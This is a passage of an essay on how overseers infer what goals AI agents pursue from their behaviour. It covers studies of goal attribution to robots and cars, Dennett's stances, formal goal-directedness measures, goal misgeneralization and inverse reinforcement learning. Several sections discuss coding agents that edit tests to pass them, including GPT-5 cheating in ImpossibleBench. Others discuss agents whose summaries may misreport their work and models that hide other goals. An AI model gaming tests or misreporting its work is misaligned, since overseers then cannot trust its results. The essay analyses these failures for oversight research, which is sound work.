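These counts are weaker evidence of what people infer from behaviour than they seem. Participants had already read a description of each agent's objectives and rewards, and were then asked what goals they thought the robot had. Many were probably repeating what they had read. Comparing the goals with the other topics is more informative. Participants said 43 times that a robot lacked knowledge and 28 times that it wasn't making decisions, although those questions were just as leading. They seem to have assumed that the robot had its goal from the start and only had to learn how to achieve it.

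It would be reasonable to assume that a new employee is pursuing the objective in a briefing, but the same assumption is doubtful for a trained agent. The objective in the briefing was the training objective. Early in training, an agent may move almost at random, so no behavioural goal predicts what it does. An observer who says at that stage that the agent wants to clean the room is describing what the developers want. One participant said that the arm was trying to "safely place it across the table for the patient". The arm's reward depended on the box's distance from the target and on delivery, and the patient appeared only in the story that came with the task.

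Participants' estimates of how much each agent had learned closely followed its actual learning curve. It is probably easier to see that an agent is improving than which outcome it is learning to pursue.

To check whether people attribute the right goals to an agent, researchers need to know something about it that the observers don't. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) knew what reward each agent had been trained on. Their agents played Coins, a game in which two players collect coins of two colours. A player earns a point for any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. The researchers trained some agents to maximise only their own reward and others to balance it against the other player's. In the first of three studies, 101 people played against both kinds for money and rated them after every round. They rated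 the second kind as much warmer and better intentioned.

People can detect a difference in training objectives from an agent's behaviour, at least when it affects their earnings. It is less clear whether "it means well" is the right description, because "it leaves my coins alone" fits the same games. The two descriptions would lead to different predictions if the rules changed so that an agent hurt its partner by taking coins of its own colour. Anyone who believed in the agent's good intentions would expect it to stop taking them, but it would probably carry on, since nothing in its training had taught it to stop.

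### Explaining a self-driving car

When people explain what a machine did, they tend to like explanations that mention a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to watch short overhead animations of traffic and explain the behaviour of a blue car. Each person saw seven of the 14 scenarios. The researchers told half of the participants that the car was self-driving and called it a "car" for the others.

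For every scenario, participants learned where the car was going and then wrote four answers: a plain description of what it did, an explanation of why it acted that way to reach its goal, an explanation of how its surroundings had influenced it, and a counterfactual explanation of what would have had to be different for it to act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. The researchers combined the ratings for how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was into a measure of quality.

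Raters slightly preferred the answers about purpose to the counterfactual ones, but they liked the answers about the car's surroundings just as much. The preference for purpose was clearer when the researchers looked at content. People rated an explanation more highly if they thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whatever question it answered. This predicted quality better than anything else the researchers measured, including the number of causes and any mention of other road users. Content is a better guide than the question because 73% of the answers mixed at least two kinds of explanation.

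People also mentioned purposes without being asked. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases that Gyevnar and colleagues counted as signs of purpose. The count is generous, because the most common phrase was "wait to" and the list also included "have to". "It waited to turn" is only a slightly higher-level description than "it stopped and then turned".

Explanations of the self-driving car referred to goals and other mental states as much as explanations of the ordinary car did. Participants need not have thought the car literally wanted things. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) distinguishes attributing a belief to a robot from believing that the robot really has one. Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that people say their laptop "won't talk to the printer".

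The ratings also don't show that the explanations were accurate. In one scenario, a car turns right and stops at a crossing while two pedestrians walk across. The explanation that it did this "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" scored 4.8 out of 5. A car that stops for any obstacle, or at every crossing, would have looked the same. The raters couldn't rule out these possibilities, and neither could the researchers, because they had animated the scenarios themselves and no trained policy controlled the car.

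Gyevnar and colleagues say it is still an open question whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a vehicle will do. There is a good argument that they should. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed, so knowing the intention is more useful than knowing the route. But this only helps if the intention has been identified correctly. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite research on much simpler systems, such as one that judges whether a driver is over the alcohol limit, where counterfactual explanations better helped people predict the system's behaviour. A counterfactual such as "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" may be less satisfying to read, but an overseer can test it.

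### What makes observers switch level

People are more likely to see a mind in a machine when they can't predict what it will do. The main evidence comes from *Making sense by making sentient* (2010), by Adam Waytz and colleagues. In one study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computers had minds. That is only a correlation, but in three further studies participants attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. In another, people rated a robot as more humanlike if they could earn money by predicting its behaviour. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley, another of the researchers, gives the example of a driver who has nothing to work out when the car starts, but who attributes a mind to it and gets angry at it when it won't.

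Attributing a mind to something also makes people feel that they understand it better. Waytz and colleagues had participants write about a puppy, a moving alarm clock, a robot and some animated shapes, describing two in human terms and two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. Waytz says it is unclear whether they were. An overseer's feeling of understanding an agent is therefore poor evidence that the overseer has identified its goal.

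In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues had a humanoid robot play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with people. Hart describes the results in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, a set of lecture slides. With some participants the robot played fairly. With others, it announced on three rounds that it had won when it had lost or tied. With a third group, it also changed its hand to the winning gesture. Participants took the false announcement alone for a malfunction but saw the change of gesture as cheating, and they attributed more agency to the robot that changed its gesture.

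Both kinds of behaviour were surprising, so surprise alone can't explain the difference. Inverse planning suggests a reason. If a faulty hand slipped at random into one of the other two gestures, it would make the winning gesture half the time, but in all three rounds only one time in eight. A robot that wants to win would make it every time. A false announcement, by contrast, is easier to explain as a scoring error.

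*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment by Litoiu and colleagues that fits this reading. People saw more agency in a robot that cheated to win than in one that cheated to lose or to tie. Cheating to lose is just as systematic, but few people expect a player to want to lose, so that goal starts with a low probability. The result may also have other causes, such as people being especially alert to cheats or looking for someone to blame when they lose.

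Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any breach of social norms would have the same effect. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds with a robot. In two of the rounds, depending on the group, the robot cheated, swore, insulted the player or, as a control, stretched its hand. In written answers afterwards, people credited the cheating robot with more agency, and with more beliefs, intentions or desires, than the robot that stretched. The differences between cheating and the other two offences weren't statistically significant, so with groups this small, swearing and insults may also have some effect. In both this experiment and the one by Short and colleagues, a hidden person operated the robot, so the intention behind the cheating was the researchers'.

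What counts as surprising also depends on the agent. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger found in *Beyond rationality* that people quickly learn an individual's odd ways of moving and discount them. Whether people explained an unnecessary movement by a goal depended on how efficiently that agent usually moved, not on how efficient the path itself was. If the same is true of software, an overseer who sees a coding agent edit a test for the first time may wonder what it is after. After fifty such edits, the overseer may think this is simply how the agent works, even though a habit could matter more than a single edit.

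Other research suggests that people start from a low level when they think about machines. Kim and Duhachek (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, argue that because artificial agents seem to have no goals of their own, people think about how these agents act rather than why. They tested how this affects persuasion in several studies with 1,668 participants in total. Boston University's summary, *Artificial intelligence and persuasion*, describes one study in which people visited a website that encouraged them to use sunscreen. Concrete arguments persuaded them more than abstract ones when the site featured an artificial doctor, but the type of argument made no difference when the doctor was human. According to UTS, the Australian university where Kim works, AI became more persuasive on questions of "why" when the researchers gave it a human name or humanlike features.

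This is indirect evidence, since people could find concrete advice from a machine more convincing for reasons unrelated to its goals, such as trusting software more with facts than with values. It also seems to conflict with the driving study, in which people explained a machine by its purposes as freely as they explained an ordinary car. But those participants were watching a car travel to a destination they had been told about, whereas the artificial doctor only gave advice. People are probably more likely to attribute a purpose to a machine they can see moving towards something than to one that answers questions.

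### Why failure can point in both directions

According to action identification theory, people switch to a lower-level description of their own action when it starts to fail. Waytz and colleagues found that people see more of a mind in a machine when it fails. People have different options in these two situations, so the results need not conflict.

When a computer freezes, its user usually has no useful lower-level description to turn to, unlike someone who spills coffee and can think about the cup and the hand. The user has no idea what the processor is doing, and "it stopped responding" is true but doesn't tell them what will happen next. Attributing a motive to the computer offers at least some kind of forecast. *Seeing Minds in Others* similarly describes how people who know little about computers fall back on intentional explanations when they are uncertain and have nothing better.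 An experiment with marbles moved by an electromagnet, which Waytz also describes, is consistent with this. People who controlled the magnet rarely spoke of the marbles' intentions, while people who didn't control it did so significantly more often.

If this is right, the same surprising behavior should lead an engineer who can read the agent's logs to explain it at a lower level of description, and a customer who can't read them to explain it at a higher one. Hilpert and colleagues found no major difference between participants with and without a background in reinforcement learning, which counts slightly against this. However, their comparison was only exploratory, and someone can know how reinforcement learning works in general without knowing why a particular agent turned left.

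The findings may also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Waytz and colleagues asked whether a machine had a mind. People who say that their computer has a mind of its own haven't named any outcome it pursues, so they haven't described its behaviour at a higher level in the sense that matters to an overseer. In Kozak and colleagues' experiment on perspective-taking, the level of description rose but mind attribution did not, which is another reason to treat the two separately. A malfunction could make people attribute more of a mind to a machine without giving them any idea what it is trying to do.

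### Measuring the level directly

Most of these experiments measure something close to level of description rather than the level itself. They count statements about goals, or record how good an explanation seems, how much of a mind people see, or which arguments persuade them. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* comes closer, with a questionnaire that tests whether people explain a robot's behaviour by mental states. But a description can include a purpose without a mental state, as in "it was built to fetch the ball", or a mental state without a purpose, as in "it felt the ball touch its hand".

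A more direct experiment would ask people to describe an agent's behaviour in their own words, order the descriptions using the word "by", and then have the same people predict what the agent does in a new situation. With a trained agent, the researchers could run the policy to see whose predictions were right. None of the experiments above combines these steps.

They also leave out agents that describe their own actions, as language agents do. Shapes, cars and the robot arm don't comment on what they are doing, so observers had to work from behaviour. A coding agent often finishes with a summary such as "Fixed the delivery fee bug", which gives the overseer a high-level description before they have inferred anything from its behaviour. Fluent language may also strengthen the impression of a mind. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots,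 lists a humanlike voice among the features that lead people to reason about a machine as they would about themselves.

An overseer can also apply inverse planning to the summary by treating it as another of the agent's actions. An agent whose goal is to fix bugs would probably write that sentence, but an agent whose goal is to pass tests might well write it too, if similar sentences had accompanied passing tests in training. If both agents are equally likely to write it, the sentence should not change the overseer's view of which goal the agent has.

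## When a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanism

Inverse planning picks the most likely goal from a list, but it assumes the agent has a goal. An overseer also has to decide whether a goal describes the behaviour better than a fixed rule, such as "when the log shows a failure, open the file listed there". The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for this, and AI researchers have since developed formulas that serve a similar purpose.

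### Three ways to predict

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, people work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, they ignore the materials and assume the thing works as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. If the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, that prediction is no longer safe, and people have to go back to physics.

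People who take the *intentional stance* towards something work out what a rational agent in its position ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. Someone who assumes that the opponent wants to win can ignore the rest without knowing anything about the opponent's brain or program.

The design stance suits trained agents badly, because it means assuming that the training objective became the behavioural goal.

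Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett's example is a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would and chose the belief and desire to fit. A goal description should let people predict something they couldn't have predicted as easily without it.

Robert Nozick, another philosopher, imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone and so would have no use for beliefs and desires. This seems to make goals depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett replies that a stockbroker can order 500 shares in General Motors with countless different finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords, and almost any of them would have the same effect on the market. Martians who knew only which movements the broker would make would miss this.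 In Dennett's view, people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. Similarly, "it makes the tests pass" covers all four methods GPT-5 used to cheat in *ImpossibleBench*, which a description of any one edit does not.

### Patterns and causes

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone can find that description. For example, listing the colours of 900 black or white dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety, takes 900 bits. If each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few mistakes, stating the rule and listing the exceptions is shorter. With enough mistakes, the exceptions take up so much space that the rule saves nothing.

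People can also ignore exceptions and accept some errors. Suppose Jones predicts the next dot with a simple rule that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated rule that is wrong less often. Both can get rich by betting on their predictions, and Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for saying that only one of them has found the real pattern. The choice of rule depends on how much the errors matter and how much work the more accurate rule takes. An overseer has a similar choice between "it makes the tests pass" and a long list of the agent's habits.

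Dennett's most extreme example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of these cells. Predicting its next move cell by cell would mean tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but an observer who takes the intentional stance only has to find a good chess move. This prediction would sometimes be wrong because the program might play badly, while the cell-by-cell prediction would always be right. A goal description can therefore be worth using even when a mechanical one is more accurate.

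According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, in the structures of the brain. Otherwise, a description could predict behaviour well without naming anything that causes it. The coding agent that has only habits would be an example.

Dennett replies that orderly behaviour doesn't need a matching order inside the system. Many small processes can together approximate what a rational agent would do, if selection has favoured systems that behave that way. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but nothing in the bird has to represent those principles. Training is also a form of selection. If reward strengthened whatever habits led to passing tests, together those habits could make the agent look as if it were trying to pass tests.

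This is a good defence of attributing behavioural goals, but it gives less reason to expect the pattern to continue in situations where selection never operated. In those situations, an agent with only habits may stall.

Dennett thinks we can learn something about a system's internal structure from how well a goal predicts its behaviour. Little about a simple thermostat is specific to temperature, since it could control a water tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. If it could also recognise shivering people, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping, it would need a much more complicated interior and could do few other jobs. By the same reasoning, the more varied the situations in which a goal predicts what a coding agent does, the less plausible it is that a few habits explain its behaviour.

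### Comparing goals with fixed rules

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It treats a system as a device when describing it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent when describing it by what it optimises. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since a goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

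Their third example is the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which reacts to each position without searching ahead. A description of the network's mechanism would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale of purpose that groups purely reactive behaviour with having no represented goal. AlphaGo's network shows why an overseer should judge whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour separately from whether the system is purely reactive or represents a goal.

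The calculation asks how probable the observed actions are if the system pursues some goal, and how probable they are if it follows some rule. Each is a weighted average over many possibilities:

P(actions | goals) = Σ w_u × P(actions | goal u)

P(actions | rules) = Σ w_d × P(actions | rule d)

The weights w express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand, and all the probabilities take the system's observations as given. If goals and rules start out equally likely as explanations, Bayes' rule gives:

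P(agent | actions) = P(actions | goals) / [P(actions | goals) + P(actions | rules)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A goal-seeker usually takes a best step towards its balloon, with an unknown error rate. A device chooses its move based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, which allows about 280 trillion rules even without randomness.

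Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, and each is the single best step towards one balloon and a wrong step for reaching the others. Under their formulas, the probability of these steps is about 1 in 44 if the triangle has a goal. If the steps follow a straight corridor, the triangle is in the same situation every time, and the probability is 1 in 286 if it follows rules instead. The odds are then 6.5 to 1 in favour of a goal. If the path winds through five situations, with two identical moves in each, the probability under the rules falls to 1 in 100,000. The odds rise to about 2,270 to 1 because the rules have to specify a move for each situation, while a single goal covers them all.

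The researchers report their results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the score was 11.3 for goals and 18.2 for rules, or about 940 to 1 in favour of a goal. A goal was also the better explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so an agent can be quite clumsy and still fit a goal description. When it ran in circles, rules were the better explanation, with a score of 18.0 against 37.5 for goals. When it set off towards one balloon and then went to another, goals that can change explained its path best, with a score of 30.3 against 64.5 for rules and 92.1 for a single fixed goal.

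Rules also did better than goals when the triangle followed walls, at 20.1 to 45.6. An observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, which wasn't among the four goals. Adding it probably wouldn't have helped much, because most moves in an open space avoid walls, while the rule "turn right at a wall" predicts a particular move.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same method to distinguish a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped working. They scripted four kinds of movement on a 20-by-20 grid and treated every accessible square as a possible goal. The odds in the last column assume that goals and rules start out equally likely.

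| Scripted behaviour | Score for goals | Score for rules | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for a goal |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for a goal |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for a rule |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 for a goal |

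For the first row, the difference is 15.1, and e^15.1 is about 3.6 million. For the random movements, the difference is 3, and e^3 is about 20. Langosco and colleagues give a probability of 0.0674 that this system is an agent, or odds of about 14 to 1 against. The figures 20 and 14 probably differ because 72 and 69 are rounded.

The method compares only two kinds of explanation, so one will usually score better even if both are useless. Over fifty random steps, giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter scores 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The rules did no better than that, and the goals did slightly worse, so odds of 20 to 1 for a rule don't mean that any rule explains the random movements. An overseer should also compare both kinds of explanation with chance.

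The second row shows that strong evidence for a goal is not evidence for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in trained agents, including one that played the video game CoinRun. The grid-world, however, contained only scripted movements, so it tests whether the calculation recovers what the researchers put in. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose.

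Choosing weights for the rules is also a problem. If every computer program counts as a possible device and shorter programs get more weight, the advantage of the goal description can't exceed a fixed amount, however long the overseer watches. This is because a program can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent is also a device with a somewhat longer description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, or making the weights depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power. They call the resulting probability subjective.

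### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing instead. They represent a goal by a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. A decision is goal-directed towards that function "to the extent that" the hypothesis that it optimises the function predicts it well. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is:

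MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, U is the utility function, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions D, each with |D| possible actions. The set Π_U contains a model policy for every level of success an agent could have at U. Each model policy reaches its level while otherwise acting as randomly as possible, so its only assumptions about the agent are the agent's goal and how well the agent achieves it. The formula takes the score of the model policy that best predicts the agent's actions and subtracts the score for guessing at random.

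Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

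A mouse with a simple reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would also score 0.69. A high score therefore means that a goal predicts behaviour better than chance, not that it predicts better than a mechanism. To find out whether it does, an overseer needs to compare the two, as *Agents and Devices* does.

Success at an easier task is also weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it, because more policies succeed. MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a small grid beside a cliff, with wind sometimes pushing it towards the edge. An optimal agent scored 37.8 when it had to reach one particular square, but between 16.8 and 21.4 when any of two, three or four squares would do.

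One of their theorems shows that instrumental goals can be hard to distinguish from final ones. Suppose a coding agent's edits can affect the user's satisfaction only by changing the test results. If each score uses the best-fitting utility function, the agent must then score at least as highly for the test results as for the user's satisfaction. So an agent that cares only about satisfying the user can score as highly for the test results as one that cares only about the tests.

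### Allowing for ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may miss the cheese however much it wants it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model that does its best scores 1, even if its best is poor, and a model that acts at random scores 0.

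To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each ability separately. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and always chooses the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17 cm and the model's towers 16.5 cm, the model would score 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

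In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while some actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appeared. The hardest task combined all of this and also required measuring.

Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given design, but no better than the other models when it also had to choose the design. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

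Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But the ranking of models was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the method measures something more general than skill at one puzzle.

The researchers measured only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may still have other goals. For example, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and a model that pursues brevity will skip measurements. The method also assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If a model doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score. Even a model that deserves a high score may have another goal that matters more to it than the one in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational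 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a different goal may behave well because doing so helps it achieve that goal, and argues for examining internal states too.

### The mouse, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which they regard as technical problems that are easy to fix.

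In one example, there is no cheese, so no route is better than any other, and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives the mouse a goal-directedness score of 0, because the goal predicts no particular move if nothing the mouse does can get it any cheese. They prove that the score is 0 for any outcome an agent can't affect.

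Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof but object that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and testing whether the mouse wants cheese would require a maze with cheese in it. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there isn't one.

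Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its behaviour is both random and optimal, much like the lectern's. With only one possible action, the highest score under MacDermott and colleagues' formula is ln 1 = 0. In a comparison of goals and rules, both would give that action a probability of 1, so watching the stone would leave the odds unchanged. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might also handle the stone, because it allows for limited abilities. However, that method's formula is undefined here, because a stone that makes full use of its abilities does no better than a random one, which means dividing zero by zero.

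In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the proof may not cover this case, because someone could model the mouse's moves as leading to different states of equal value. The definition still gives a score of 0, because the goal doesn't favour any move when all are equally good. The score could be higher if the mouse cared how soon it fell in, but that would be a different goal.

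These cases don't defeat the formal accounts, but the last one points to a remaining problem. Someone has to choose which outcomes to consider, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that their measure depends heavily on this choice. If the outcomes include the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because some utility function values exactly those actions. If the outcomes omit the one the agent really pursues, the agent's score may be misleadingly low. For example, an overseer who records only whether the tests pass won't discover that an agent avoids editing the payment code.

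Other agents cause further difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each of which has to guess what the other will do. Working out the best strategies for both requires game theory, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the second agent's policy is fixed, an overseer can avoid some of this by treating that agent as part of the environment, but this won't work if the two agents keep adapting to each other.

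Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is more general and starts from Dennett's view that several interpretations of a system may all be valid if each predicts it well. They argue that anyone who accepts this has given up on measuring goals objectively, because a score describes how well a system fits a particular model, not a property the system has by itself.

The score depends on the model, but that doesn't make it merely a matter of opinion. A car's speed also depends on whether one measures it relative to the road or to another car, but once that is settled, the speed is an objective fact. Likewise, two people who agree on the possible goals and rules, the prior weights and the environment should compute the same score for an agent. The analogy is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another, but there is no general way to convert a score from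 one set of possible goals to another. Saying that an agent is "80% goal-directed" therefore means little without specifying towards what, compared with what, and in which situations.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. An overseer could use one to show that "it makes the tests pass" predicts a coding agent's behaviour better than both chance and a list of habits. But the same evidence may fit "it makes these tests pass" and "it makes any tests pass" equally well.

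## How broad or narrow a goal is, and why behaviour may not settle it

An overseer can be right that an agent pursues a goal and still be wrong about how broad the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of granularity and illustrate it with the mouse in the maze. The mouse goes to the cheese and eats it, but its goal could have been that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger.

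### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

These answers differ in level and in breadth. "It wants to end its hunger" is a higher-level description than "it wants this cheese", because the mouse would end its hunger by eating the cheese. "It wants any cheese" is at the same level as "it wants this cheese" but is broader. Adding a condition makes a goal narrower, as when a tennis player wants to win in under an hour rather than just to win.

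Suppose ten facts are true of the cheese, such as that it is yellow, fresh and in the corner. A goal could require or ignore each of them, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible goals. The mouse achieves all of them by eating this one piece. If the goal is a plain list of requirements, ten more mazes, each changing one fact, would identify it. But nobody can list every relevant fact in advance, and some goals aren't plain lists. Rajcic and Søgaard mention wanting cheese with olives but not cheese on its own.

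The problem is less serious for an overseer who wants to predict behaviour, because only features of the environment that will vary matter. If all the cheese the mouse will ever meet is yellow, "yellow cheese" and "any cheese" lead to the same predictions. But overseers often don't know which features will vary.

### Why success in training is weak evidence

For trained agents, the problem can be stated as an argument:

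1. Training strengthens behaviour according to the reward it earns in the situations that occur in training.
2. In those situations, several goals lead to the same behaviour, or to behaviour that earns almost the same reward.
3. So an agent's success in training can't show which of these goals it has.

If an agent has learned an unintended goal, people may not notice until it meets a situation where that goal and the intended one require different actions. Competently pursuing the wrong goal in such a situation is called *goal misgeneralization*.

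The two goals don't have to coincide perfectly in training. Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese in each of 100 training mazes, and the cheese is in the corner in 98 of them. A mouse that always finds the cheese earns 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns at least 98, and slightly more if it runs into the cheese on the way in the other two mazes. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, and a developer might well accept one that earns within 2% of the maximum reward.

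In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of training situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Let ε be the largest shortfall in reward at which a policy still counts as good enough in training, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one good-enough policy pursues the proxy everywhere. Training could therefore produce this policy, but the theorem does not show that it is likely to.

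### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Watching the agent more closely might seem to help. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to work out an agent's reward function from what it does. For a trained agent, that reward function corresponds to the behavioural goal, not the training objective. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward function R belongs to the set if, for every action a,

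(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The condition therefore requires that no single action would lead, on average, to better states than the policy's own choice. Many reward functions usually meet it. One that gives zero reward everywhere always does, because it makes all actions equally good.

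Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why the reward remains uncertain. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because different numbers can express the same preferences. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. An overseer can ignore this difference, since it never affects behaviour. Amin and Singh also include the all-zero reward in this category.

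*Experimental unidentifiability* is more serious. The reward functions really are different, but the agent hasn't been in a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from anywhere in a maze. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is somewhat rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding too.

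That choice also shows roughly how much y is worth. Suppose the agent stays wherever it arrives and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8. If it prefers y at 4 steps to x at 11, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x. If it prefers x when x is only 10 steps away, y is worth at most 0.8⁶, or 26%, as much.

An experimenter who could freely change an agent's environment could identify its rewards with few experiments. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, with many pairs in each experiment. The experimenter then finds, for every other state, which gamble between the best and the worst the agent considers equally good. For 100 states, about 21 experiments would place each reward within 1% of the range between the lowest and highest rewards. Cao, Cohen and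 Szpruch show that, for agents whose choices are partly random, observing how an agent acts on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity about what that reward is.

### What if the agent is bad at getting what it wants?

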